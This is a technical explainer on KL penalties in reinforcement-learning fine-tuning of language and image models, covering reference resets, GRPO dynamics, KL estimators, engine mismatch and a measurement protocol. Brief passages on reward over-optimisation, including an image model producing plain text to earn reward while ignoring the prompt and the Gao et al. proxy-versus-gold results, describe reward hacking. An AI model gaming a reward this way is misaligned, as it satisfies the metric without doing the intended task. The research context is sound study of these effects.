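KL grows even faster than the tilt. With a Gaussian reward, KL is proportional to λ². If four equal stages each end 4 nats from their own reference, the final model is therefore 64 nats from the original, even though the logged KL never exceeds 4.

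Resets have a large effect only if the penalty was limiting how far the policy moved. A stage with total step size s adds (1 − exp(−βs))/β to the tilt λ. With β = 0.1, four stages of s = 50 reach λ ≈ 40, while a single run of the same total length reaches 10. With β = 0.001 and four stages of s = 5, λ reaches 19.95 with resets and 19.80 without.

Other recipes move the reference gradually, using a running average of the model's weights. Suppose the reference's tilt follows the policy's at rate γ. The gap between the two settles at 1/(β + γ), and both tilts then keep growing at γ/(β + γ) times the unpenalised rate. Averaging weights doesn't average log-probabilities exactly, but Zhu and colleagues also expect it to slow the growth rather than stop it. Adding a second penalty with the original model as its reference stops the growth. In the idealised dynamics, the tilt levels off at 1 divided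 by the second penalty's coefficient, however fast the other reference moves.

Zhu and colleagues trained an image model to produce legible text and compared slow and fast updates of the reference model. With fast updates, the reward rose sooner, but the KL from the pretrained model became large and erratic. The images degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds, which earned the reward but left out the rest of the prompt.

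### How real updates differ

The derivation assumes that every update uses the exact reward of every response, on a fixed scale. It also assumes that each response has its own adjustable log-probability and that the penalty has the correct gradient. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and some departures change the tilt a lot.

Sampling makes a GRPO update differ from the idealised one. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat each response as having a separate log-probability. In one GRPO group, every sampled response moves by the step size times its advantage, as in the idealised update, but the unsampled responses don't move. In a group of 16, a response with a probability of 1% appears 0.16 times on average, and one with a probability of 50% appears eight times. At equal advantage, the rare response therefore rises 50 times more slowly.

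Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate the resulting path for GRPO with 0/1 rewards, no penalty and no clipping. If p is the success rate on a prompt, t is the number of gradient steps and η is the learning rate, then

dp/dt = η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

Progress is slow when either success or failure is rare. Late in training, the failure rate is about 4/(ηt)², so doubling the length of the run divides the failure rate by four and adds only about 1.4 to λ. In the idealised dynamics, doubling the length would double λ.

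The tilt also varies between prompts. Solving the equation for three prompts at ηt = 20 gives:

| Success rate of the base model | Success rate after training | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.7% | 5.7 |
| 1% | 54% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8 |

With exact idealised updates and an unnormalised reward, all three prompts would have the same λ. Here the hardest prompt has barely moved, so a β_eff fitted to the average over prompts could be badly wrong for hard prompts.

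Rad and colleagues also find that if training continues for long enough, the correct response that was most common at the start ends up with all the probability. A tilted policy would instead preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses. For example, suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, with its most common successful method appearing in 8% of all responses and other successful methods in 12%. An infinite tilt raises the success rate to 100%, keeps the methods in proportion, and ends 1.6 nats from the base model. If the most common method takes over completely and its responses keep their relative odds, the success rate is also 100%, but the distance is 2.5 nats.

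Another departure arises because responses to all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Yu and colleagues show that the probability of an unsampled response moves according to how well its gradient aligns with those of the sampled responses, and that its own reward isn't used. Some of this movement is useful, since a method learned on one problem can help with the next, but the rest adds KL without adding reward.

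Most runs use Adam, which divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. With β = 0, multiplying every reward by ten therefore barely changes Adam's updates, whereas in the derivation it would make the tilt grow ten times as fast. This means we can't calculate s by multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps. Adam also largely undoes any overall shrinkage in the gradient, so a run may slow down less near the end than Rad and colleagues' equation implies.

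*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) describes an algorithm whose design comes close to the idealised update. It takes a group of sampled responses, multiplies their probabilities under the sampling policy by exp(standardised reward), and trains the model to match the result. If an update fits this target exactly, it adds 1 to the tilt among the sampled responses, in units of standard deviations. The value of s for a prompt would therefore be roughly the number of times training had visited that prompt. PPO and GRPO have no such explicit target for each step.

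### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments without a penalty

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known study of how far PPO moves with no KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examines how optimising a flawed reward affects the true one. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

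The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the following curves fitted the gold score, where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods:

PPO: d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) with PPO and at d = a/(2b) with best-of-n. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked at a higher KL. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started from a better score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

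Without a penalty, KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of PPO steps. The derivation above predicts this, because λ is proportional to s and KL is proportional to λ². But any steady movement in one direction would produce the same curve. The result does suggest that the policy drifted consistently, because KL would have grown about linearly if the policy had wandered at random.

One set of experiments varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Larger coefficients made the KL level off sooner. But the gold score at a given KL didn't depend on the coefficient, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. The equivalence between a run stopped at s and a converged run with β = 1/s predicts this.

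The proxy scores don't fit the equivalence, because the penalised runs scored higher than the unpenalised ones at the same KL, and identical policies would have scored the same. Some of the KL in the unpenalised runs therefore came from changes that didn't raise the proxy score. The penalised runs' higher proxy scores brought no gain in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the lack of gain might depend heavily on hyperparameters.

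PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues say this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, with a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, while each PPO step builds on the last. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, the gold scores were much closer, and PPO's peak was slightly higher. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A PPO run that reaches a KL of 30 nats can correspond to a much smaller tilt than the theory gives for 30 nats.

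"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also considers retraining the reward model on fresh data several times during training. Its calculation assumes that √KL adds up across the rounds. With a Gaussian reward, √KL is proportional to λ, so tilts add up in the same way when the reference is replaced. For a fixed total distance d, splitting the run into k rounds raises the predicted gold score by bd log k. The paper does not test this prediction.

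### Later evidence on what a small penalty does

Results for image models seem to contradict the finding that a penalty only acts like early stopping. Zhu and colleagues report scores for Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, with and without a KL penalty. The task score is the reward used in training. ImageReward and PickScore are models of human preference that played no part in it:

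| Task and training | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, before training | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Composition, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Composition, with penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Legible text, before training | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Legible text, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Legible text, with penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The penalty barely lowered the task score and prevented the loss of quality. But this comparison holds the task score fixed, while Gao and colleagues held KL fixed. In their experiments, penalised runs reached a given proxy score at a lower KL. Once the gold score is past its peak, a lower KL means a higher gold score. The image results could therefore follow the same curves as the language results, but the table has no KL values to check this.

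Kaddour found that a KL penalty helped a small transformer learn to reverse a sequence of binary tokens. The model got a reward only if the whole sequence was right. For sequences of length 7, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. At length 8 the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and on longer sequences GRPO without the penalty learned almost nothing. Early stopping could explain this only if the unpenalised runs had first reached a low error rate and then got worse. Kaddour describes the penalty as GRPO's main stabiliser when rewards are sparse, but the experiment is weak evidence of how large pretrained models behave.

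A penalty can also become too strong late in a run. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that continued training from the checkpoint of an earlier stage, with a token-level k3 penalty in the loss. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model, and the KL fell rapidly towards zero. In the idealised dynamics, a policy that starts a stage with tilt λ0 follows

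λ = 1/β + (λ0 − 1/β) exp(−βs)

so the tilt falls only if it starts above 1/β, and it never falls below 1/β. A drop almost to zero means that the reward was hardly pushing back. One possible reason is that the reward's push weakens as the model solves more of its prompts, while the penalty's pull depends only on distance. β = 0.001 might then do almost nothing in the first hundred steps and a good deal in the last hundred.

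### Published recipes

Recent recipes for reasoning models and agents mostly use a very small KL coefficient or none. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 reasoning models gives the settings for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model. Lambert's lecture covers several newer recipes, including an OLMo-2-7B run that also trained directly on a base model and has public training logs. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe for agents that complete tasks in a computer terminal.

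| Recipe | Nominal β | Other settings that affect the distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Reference replaced every 400 steps, over 10,400 steps |
| DAPO | 0 | Asymmetric clipping |
| OLMo-2-7B with GRPO | 0 | About 1 million episodes |
| GLM-5 | 0 | Clipping or masking relative to recent policies |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 0 | No reference policy |
| TMAX | 0 | DPPO masking, at most 500 steps, best checkpoint kept |

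For R1-Zero, the formula for repeated stages gives an upper limit of K/β = 26/0.001 = 26,000, in units of standard deviations because GRPO normalises the reward. The run can't have come close to this limit, because a stage would need s ≈ 3,000, or 7.5 per step, to get within 5% of 1/β in 400 steps. A single step would then multiply the odds of a response by about 1,800 for each standard deviation of extra reward. At realistic step sizes, the resets would have added very little to the tilt. Their main effect may have been to reset to zero the k3 penalty's strong pull on tokens that had become rare.

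Anyone measuring the KL of such a model should use the original base model as the reference, because a training log that compares the policy with the latest replacement reference covers only the most recent 400 steps.

In the OLMo-2 run, the reward climbed throughout while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. With 0/1 rewards, the KL can plateau without a penalty, because even an infinite tilt has a finite KL. Of all the policies that always succeed, the infinitely tilted one is the closest to the base model in KL.

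Lambert's lecture also cites a 2026 study, *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions close to the original policy, even without a penalty. This finding is hard to reconcile with Rad and colleagues' result that one correct response eventually takes over, unless runs usually stop well before then.

GLM-5's developers dropped the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", as quoted by Lambert. He adds that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so there is less need for a penalty.

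Ivison and colleagues trained with and without a KL penalty. The runs without one often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but gave lower reward overall, so the final recipe uses β = 0. The paper doesn't give the coefficient or the size of either effect. Instead of a penalty, the researchers relied on DPPO's masking, groups of 32 responses, and higher numerical precision in the model's output layer. Instability grew after about ten turns of interaction and didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

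They also evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps on a smaller benchmark and kept the best one. This is early stopping, so the effective KL strength depends partly on which step they chose. If the tilt grew steadily, a checkpoint from step 200 would have half the λ of one from step 400 and about a quarter of the KL, even though both used the same configuration file.

The TMAX run also shows that a typical prompt's λ depends little on updates from training on that prompt. Each step trained on 8 prompts, so 500 steps used at most 4,000 of the roughly 14,600 tasks in the dataset, and most tasks never contributed a gradient. Any tilt the final model has on the unused tasks came from training on other tasks, through shared parameters, and no formula based on β or s gives its size.

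## Measuring how far the trained model has moved

Inferring the tilt from the distance requires the distance used in the theory, which is KL(π || π0) over whole responses to each prompt. Here π is the final policy, π0 is the model that training originally started from, and the responses are fresh samples from π. The KL curve in a training log usually differs from this definition in at least one way, and the values sometimes differ by a factor of thousands.

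Nobody can sum over every possible response, but the quantity splits into next-token terms:

KL(π || π0) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) || π0(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Each term compares the two models' next-token distributions after text that the trained model, π, wrote. Token-level and whole-response KL are therefore the same measurement if the code sums the token values and the text comes from π, and they differ only when used as training penalties.

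### How logged KL differs

Many logs give KL as a mean per token. Even 0.01 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens. Multiplying the logged value by the mean response length recovers the mean total per response only if the code pooled all the tokens in the batch before averaging. Suppose two responses have 100 and 1,900 tokens, and each has a total log-ratio of 10 nats. Pooling gives 0.01 nats per token, and multiplying by the mean length of 1,000 gives the correct 10 nats. If the code averages within each response first, it logs 0.053, and the same multiplication gives 53 nats.

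Logged KL may also come from stale samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, examine the usual estimate in open-source PPO code. It reweights old responses by π/π_old, where π_old is the sampling policy, but leaves π_old in the log-ratio. Its mean is

KL(π || π0) − KL(π || π_old)

so it omits the distance between the sampling policy and the current one. That may be only a fraction of a nat when the samples are one round old, but it can be much more in asynchronous training. k3 has a related problem. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

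Reweighting whole responses would correct this in principle, but it wastes most of the data. If the log-weights are roughly Gaussian, 1,000 responses from a copy of the model 2 nats away are about as informative as 18 fresh ones. Sampling again from the final checkpoint is simpler.

If the recipe replaces the reference model during training, as R1-Zero's did, the logged KL reflects only the steps since the last replacement. Using a running average of the trained model's weights as the reference has a similar effect. In Zhang and Ba's preferred setting, the reference updates every 10 steps to a mix of 99% its old weights and 1% the current model's, so the logged KL mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so.

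Sampling settings can distort the measurement even with the right model and reference. *Top-p* sampling discards the least likely words at each position, and a temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the probabilities an engine reports can then differ from those it used to draw the token. Suppose the model is still identical to the reference and gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 96% and 4%. If the code compares the adjusted probabilities with the reference's unadjusted ones, the measured KL is 0.024 nats at that position, or 24 nats over 1,000 similar positions, although the true value is zero. The formula for the tilted policy describes the full distribution, so the measurement should use a temperature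 of 1 and no truncation.

### Bias, variance and sign of k1, k2 and k3

Any of the three estimators from the earlier discussion of gradients can be used to estimate the KL from fresh samples. Schulman (2020) compared them in *Approximating KL Divergence*, using 10 million samples from a normal distribution and a shifted copy of that distribution as the reference. The first two rows of the table are Schulman's results, and the last row extends the same calculation to 6 nats. All figures are multiples of the true KL. k1 and k3 are unbiased.

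| True KL (nats) | k1, standard deviation | k2, bias | k2, standard deviation | k3, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 3 | 3.7 | 67 |

When the true KL is 0.005 nats, a realistic value for one token of a lightly trained model, k1 needs 40,000 samples to reach a standard error of 10%, while k3 needs about 200. This difference explains why k3 is popular. At 6 nats, which is more typical of a whole response, k1 needs about 33 samples and k3 about 450,000. The mean of k2 at that KL is 24 nats, a bias of 300%.

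k1 can be negative for a single response, and even for a small batch, although the true KL never is. Those negative values should stay in the average, because dropping them or setting them to zero would bias it upwards. If the mean of a large sample is negative by several standard errors, something is wrong, and the likeliest explanation is that the responses didn't come from the policy whose probabilities the code used.

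### A word the policy almost never uses

The normal distributions in Schulman's test have no outcome that the reference produces often but the policy almost never produces, whereas training a language model creates many such outcomes. Suppose only two words are possible at some position. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives one of them 0.0001. The true KL is then 0.692 nats.

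| Estimate | If the common word is sampled | If the rare word is sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −8.5 | 0.692 | 0.09 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 36 | 0.244 | 0.36 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 4,990 | 0.692 | 50 |

A batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of missing the rare word. When that happens, k3 is 0.193 for every sample, so its estimated standard error is zero even though the estimate is 72% too low. If the rare word appears once, the average of k3 rises to 5.2. The average of k1 is 0.69 without the rare word and 0.68 with it.

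This happens because the term k3 adds to k1, e^(−ℓ) − 1, averages to zero only over the full distribution. Each word contributes π × (π0/π) = π0, its reference probability, to the mean of e^(−ℓ). Half of that mean therefore comes from a word that appears once in 10,000 samples. In general, k3 falls short by roughly the total reference probability of the words the sample missed.

On ordinary tokens, whose probabilities have barely changed, k3 is close to ℓ²/2. It varies little from one token to the next, and the logged curve looks smooth. The large terms come from tokens that training has suppressed, which the policy hardly ever produces.

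The shortfall adds up over a long response. Suppose that at each of 1,000 positions, training has removed nearly all the probability from words that made up 5% of the reference distribution, and has scaled up the other words equally. The true KL is about 51 nats, and k1 gives 51. If none of the suppressed words appear in the sample, k3 gives 1.3. When a log contains both estimates for the same tokens, a k3 curve that stays far below the k1 curve is a sign of this problem.

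### Summing over the vocabulary

A language model computes probabilities for every possible next token before it draws one. Amini and colleagues' estimator uses all of them. For each sampled response, it replaces every token's log-ratio with the exact KL at that position:

Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) · log [ π(v | x, y_<t) / π0(v | x, y_<t) ]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional mean in this way is called Rao–Blackwellisation. The resulting estimate has the right mean and can't be negative. In the two-word example, it gives 0.692 from a single sample, whichever word comes up. Over longer responses, some noise remains because the text before each position is still random.

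Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write positive film reviews with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and measured how much each estimate varied between subsamples:

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
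|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of responses would. These figures appear to be for the average over all 512 prompts. If so, a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats under k1, close to the 3.7 nats that a Gaussian reward would give at this KL.

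Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of k3 to numerical instability in computing π0/π. The mean would also be low if the sample missed rare responses. When the code applies k3 to whole responses, the average of k3 can be at most 1 nat below the average of k1, and here it is 0.48 nats below.

The Rao–Blackwellised estimate can have a higher variance than k1. The paper offers a proof that it never does, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which has two of the same authors, gives a counterexample. This matters here because the tilted policy for a 0/1 reward is one of the exceptions. With a very strong tilt, every correct response has the same log-ratio, −log p, where p is the base model's success rate, so k1 on whole responses has no variance.

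For example, suppose the base model starts with A or B equally often and succeeds 10% of the time after A and 30% after B. Its overall success rate is 20%, so k1 gives log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats for every response from the fully tilted policy. If one more token determines whether the response is correct, the Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 2.43 nats after A and 1.33 after B. Its average is still 1.61, but it now varies between responses.

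On real models, Re and colleagues found that the vocabulary sum usually helps, and that it helps most when the two models are close:

| Models compared | Variance relative to k1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.32 |
| Successive versions of Gemma-2 in one training series | 0.06 to 0.11 |

k1 had the lower variance on 1.5% of all prompts, but on 12.3% of those for Tülu-3. Re and colleagues' remedy is to combine the two estimates as

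k1 − α (k1 − RB)

where RB is the Rao–Blackwellised value. Any fixed α gives the right mean. The best choice is the covariance of k1 with k1 − RB, divided by the variance of k1 − RB. Choosing α from one part of the data and applying it to the rest avoids introducing a bias. Among the prompts where the vocabulary sum had increased the variance, fitting α brought the median ratio down from 1.134 to 0.974.

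The sum adds little computation, but memory can be a problem. Storing one model's probabilities for 5,000 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 takes 3 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Code can avoid this by processing the response in blocks and keeping one number per position. Zhang and Ba also save memory by summing over only the most likely tokens and drawing one extra token to represent the rest. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) considers substitutes for training that need even fewer resources. Drawing several extra tokens at each position keeps the mean correct. Merging the whole vocabulary into two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, needs no extra storage but can only lower the KL.

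### Numerical mismatch as a noise floor

Numerical differences between inference and training engines affect clipping, and they also limit how small a KL anyone can measure. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists several causes, including different orders of summation and some inference engines storing intermediate results at lower precision. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the engines may also round at different points in the calculation.

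*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The mean absolute difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could be near 1.0, which means one engine gave the token almost three times the probability the other did. In an example from an 8-billion-parameter model, the two engines' probabilities were close for most words of a sentence, but at one position each engine gave the highest probability to a different word.

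If the policy's probabilities come from one engine and the reference's from the other, this disagreement adds to the measured KL. Before fine-tuning, the policy and reference are the same model, so the measured KL comes entirely from the engines and is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 per token, the measured KL is 0.0002 nats per token, or 1 nat over 5,000 tokens. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 6 nats over the same 5,000 tokens, as much as one of Ziegler and colleagues' targets for an entire run.

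A log can also fail to show the disagreement. The same paper describes two GRPO runs with falling reward. The KL between the current and sampling policies rose noticeably when the code used the probabilities recorded by the inference engine. But when the training engine recomputed those probabilities, the KL stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40.

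Scoring both models with the same engine removes most of the floor, but the tokens still come from the inference engine's slightly different policy. Repeated scoring may also give different results, because a change in batch size can alter the order of summation. The diagnostic study removed the mismatch completely by using the same model code and fixed-order calculations in both engines. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes FP16, a number format with finer rounding, as a simpler remedy.

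### A measurement protocol

1. Take the final checkpoint and the original reference, with the same tokeniser and prompt format, and choose prompts at random from the distribution of interest.
2. Generate responses from the final checkpoint at a temperature of 1, without truncation. Let them run to their natural end if possible, because cutting them off can only lower the KL.
3. Score every response under both models with the same engine and settings. Include the end-of-text token, since training may have changed when the model stops. Leave out the prompt and any text that came from a tool.
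4. For each response, save the summed log-ratio (k1), the Rao–Blackwellised sum and the length. Average within each prompt, then across prompts.
5. Repeat the procedure with the reference model in place of the trained one.

The confidence interval has to treat each prompt as a cluster, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent evidence about the average over prompts. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the 95% interval is the overall mean ± 1.96 s/√P, where P is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt mean KLs. Resampling whole prompts with replacement gives a similar interval and is more reliable when a few prompts have extreme KLs.

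How to divide the responses among prompts depends on the aim. Suppose the KL is around 6 nats, responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3.5 nats under k1, and the true KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats. For a total of 2,000 responses:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error of the average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.16 |
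| 50 | 40 | 0.43 |

Treating the responses to 50 prompts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.10, less than a quarter of the true standard error. More prompts always improve the estimate of the average, but the tilt can differ between prompts, and measuring that takes many responses to each one. Under the same assumptions, 16 responses to a prompt give its KL with a standard error of about 0.9 nats, and 64 responses reduce that to about 0.4. A reasonable compromise is 500 prompts with 4 responses each, plus 64 responses each for a random 50 of them.

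The repeat with the reference model should give zero, because the true KL between a model and itself is zero, and it needs to be run in two versions. In the first, one engine supplies both sets of probabilities, and a nonzero result means that the scoring isn't reproducible. The second uses the inference engine's recorded probabilities for the policy and the training engine's for the reference. This measures the noise floor in nats per response. The floor grows with length, so the responses should be about as long as the trained model's. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes the numerical discrepancy as roughly constant during training, so the reference model's floor should be a fair estimate of the trained model's. If the second version gives 1 nat, a cross-engine reading of 2 nats for the trained model is weak evidence of movement,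 but a reading of 50 nats is barely affected.

The cross-engine check also catches mistakes such as a wrong prompt format in one engine or log-probabilities that include a temperature adjustment. It won't catch a wrong sampling temperature if both engines report unadjusted probabilities, because the log-ratios are then close to zero whichever tokens the engine drew. Comparing the average of −log π over the sampled tokens with the average entropy of the next-token distributions can reveal that error. The two should match, apart from sampling error, if the samples come from the model's full distribution. In the earlier example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, but samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 give an average −log π of 0.20.

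## Working back from achieved KL to an effective temperature

We can invert the theory to calculate a tilt strength from the achieved KL, measured on fresh responses from the final model. The only other input is the distribution of rewards among the base model's responses.

### The KL curve of the tilted policy

The calculation starts from the earlier formula for the tilted policy's KL on a single prompt,

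KL(λ) = λA′(λ) − A(λ)

where A(λ) = log E_π0[exp(λr)] and A′(λ) is the tilted policy's mean reward. The slope of this curve is

dKL/dλ = λA″(λ) = λ Var_λ(r)

where Var_λ(r) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. This slope is positive whenever λ is positive and the rewards differ at all. KL therefore rises steadily with λ, and each KL below the curve's upper limit corresponds to exactly one λ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, define the best policy for a given KL budget this way, as the tilted policy whose KL equals the budget.

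As λ grows, the tilted policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and its KL approaches −log P0(highest reward), where P0 is the probability that a base response earns that reward. For the strategy with a 1% share and one unit of extra reward, the limit is log 100, or 4.605 nats. The curve is nearly flat close to the limit, rising only from 4.56 nats at λ = 10 to 4.605 at λ = 20. A measurement of 4.56 ± 0.1 nats therefore shows only that λ is at least 8.8. If the measured KL is above the limit, no λ fits, and at least part of the movement had nothing to do with reward.

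The curve is also flat near λ = 0, where KL grows as λ². With a reward standard deviation of 1, a measured KL of 0.1 ± 0.05 nats is compatible with any λ from 0.32 to 0.55.

### A Gaussian example

When the base rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, KL(λ) = λ²σ²/2, so

λ = √(2·KL) / σ

Suppose that σ = 1, the configuration file gives β = 0.05, and the final model is 8 nats from the base model. Then λ = √16 = 4 and β_eff = 0.25, five times the nominal coefficient. At the nominal β, λ would be 20, the KL would be 200 nats, and reward would rise by 20 standard deviations. The run reached a fifth of that tilt and 4% of that KL.

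Sampling error in the KL does little harm here. The slope of the curve at λ = 4 is also 4, so an error of 0.16 nats shifts λ by only 0.04. The shape of the reward distribution matters far more. All four distributions below have a standard deviation of 1, and in each case the tilted policy is 8 nats from the base model:

| Rewards under the base model | λ | β_eff |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with a long upper tail | 0.91 | 1.1 |
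| Gaussian | 4 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 2,340 | 0.0004 |
| Exponential, with a long lower tail and a fixed maximum | 8,100 | 0.0001 |

A slight tilt is enough to reach responses far better than average when the rewards have a long upper tail. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, a policy 8 nats from the base must concentrate on roughly the best 1 in 8,000 base responses. Those responses have nearly the same reward, so λ must be enormous to favour them over the ones just below. At this distance, we can infer almost nothing about λ from the standard deviation alone, and the calculation needs the actual upper tail.

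### Searching for λ with a pool of base responses

The most direct way to include the tail is to sample it. The procedure is:

1. Take the prompts used to measure the achieved KL. Draw N responses to each from the original reference policy at a temperature of 1, and score them with the training reward in its original units.
2. For a trial value of λ, give response i the weight w_i = exp(λ(r_i − r_max)) / Σ_j exp(λ(r_j − r_max)). Subtracting the pool's highest reward, r_max, doesn't change the weights, but it prevents numerical overflow.
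3. Compute the pool's KL, Σ_i w_i log(N·w_i), which compares the weights with equal weights of 1/N.
4. Average this KL over prompts. If it is below the achieved KL, increase λ; if it is above, decrease λ. Repeat until they match, then take β_eff = 1/λ.

The pool's KL also rises steadily with λ, so bisection finds the right value. Every trial reuses the same responses and rewards, so the search takes almost no compute. The theory has a single λ, so all prompts share it. Solving for each prompt separately and averaging would estimate a different quantity, and would fail on any prompt whose measured KL exceeds its limit. Resampling whole prompts gives a confidence interval, as it does for the achieved KL.

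Aouad and colleagues used their pools of 8,192 responses per prompt for the forward half of this calculation, to study how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation. A 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled up to 300,000 response pairs, and smaller proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on those labels. The researchers then tilted each pool by the proxy's score and calculated the weighted gold reward and the KL. They also applied best-of-n to the same pools.

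The peak gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of labelled pairs. When the labels had no noise, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Tilting gave almost identical fits. For the smallest proxy, the form explained 99.1% of the variation with tilting and 99.2% with best-of-n, though log M fit that proxy's data about as well as √(log M). The two methods are therefore nearly interchangeable for locating the peak of a gold-reward curve.

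Aouad and colleagues trained no policies with reinforcement learning, and they list policy training as future work. Their study shows that pool tilting is practical, but it can't show whether a real run ends near the tilted policy. They correctly describe the KL as exact on each pool, but a pool's KL can differ a great deal from the KL of the model that generated it.

### How large the pool has to be

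Reweighting a pool of N responses cannot give a KL above log N, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 responses, and the estimate becomes unreliable well below that limit. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, 1/Σw_i², which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would carry as much information as the weighted pool.

In theory, the effective sample size is about N/(1 + χ²), where 1 + χ² is the base-model average of the squared probability ratio π_λ/π0. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, in a study of rare events, that exp(KL) is at most 1 + χ² and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The effective sample size is therefore at most about N/exp(KL). For Gaussian rewards, 1 + χ² equals exp(2·KL), so the effective sample size should fall to 1 when the KL reaches half of log N, or 4.5 nats for a pool of 8,192.

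The next table shows the consequences for Gaussian rewards with σ = 1. It uses a typical pool, made by replacing the 8,192 random rewards with evenly spaced quantiles of the Gaussian:

| Achieved KL (nats) | True λ | λ found with the pool | Effective sample size at the true λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 280 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3.4 | 33 |
| 8.0 | 4 | 7.6 | 9 |

At 8 nats, the search returns β_eff = 0.13 instead of 0.25. The highest reward in the pool is about 3.8, but the exact tilted policy has a mean reward of 4, so the pool has too few responses where that policy puts most of its probability. The KL estimated from the pool at λ = 4 is therefore only 5.5 nats, and the search keeps raising λ to reach 8.

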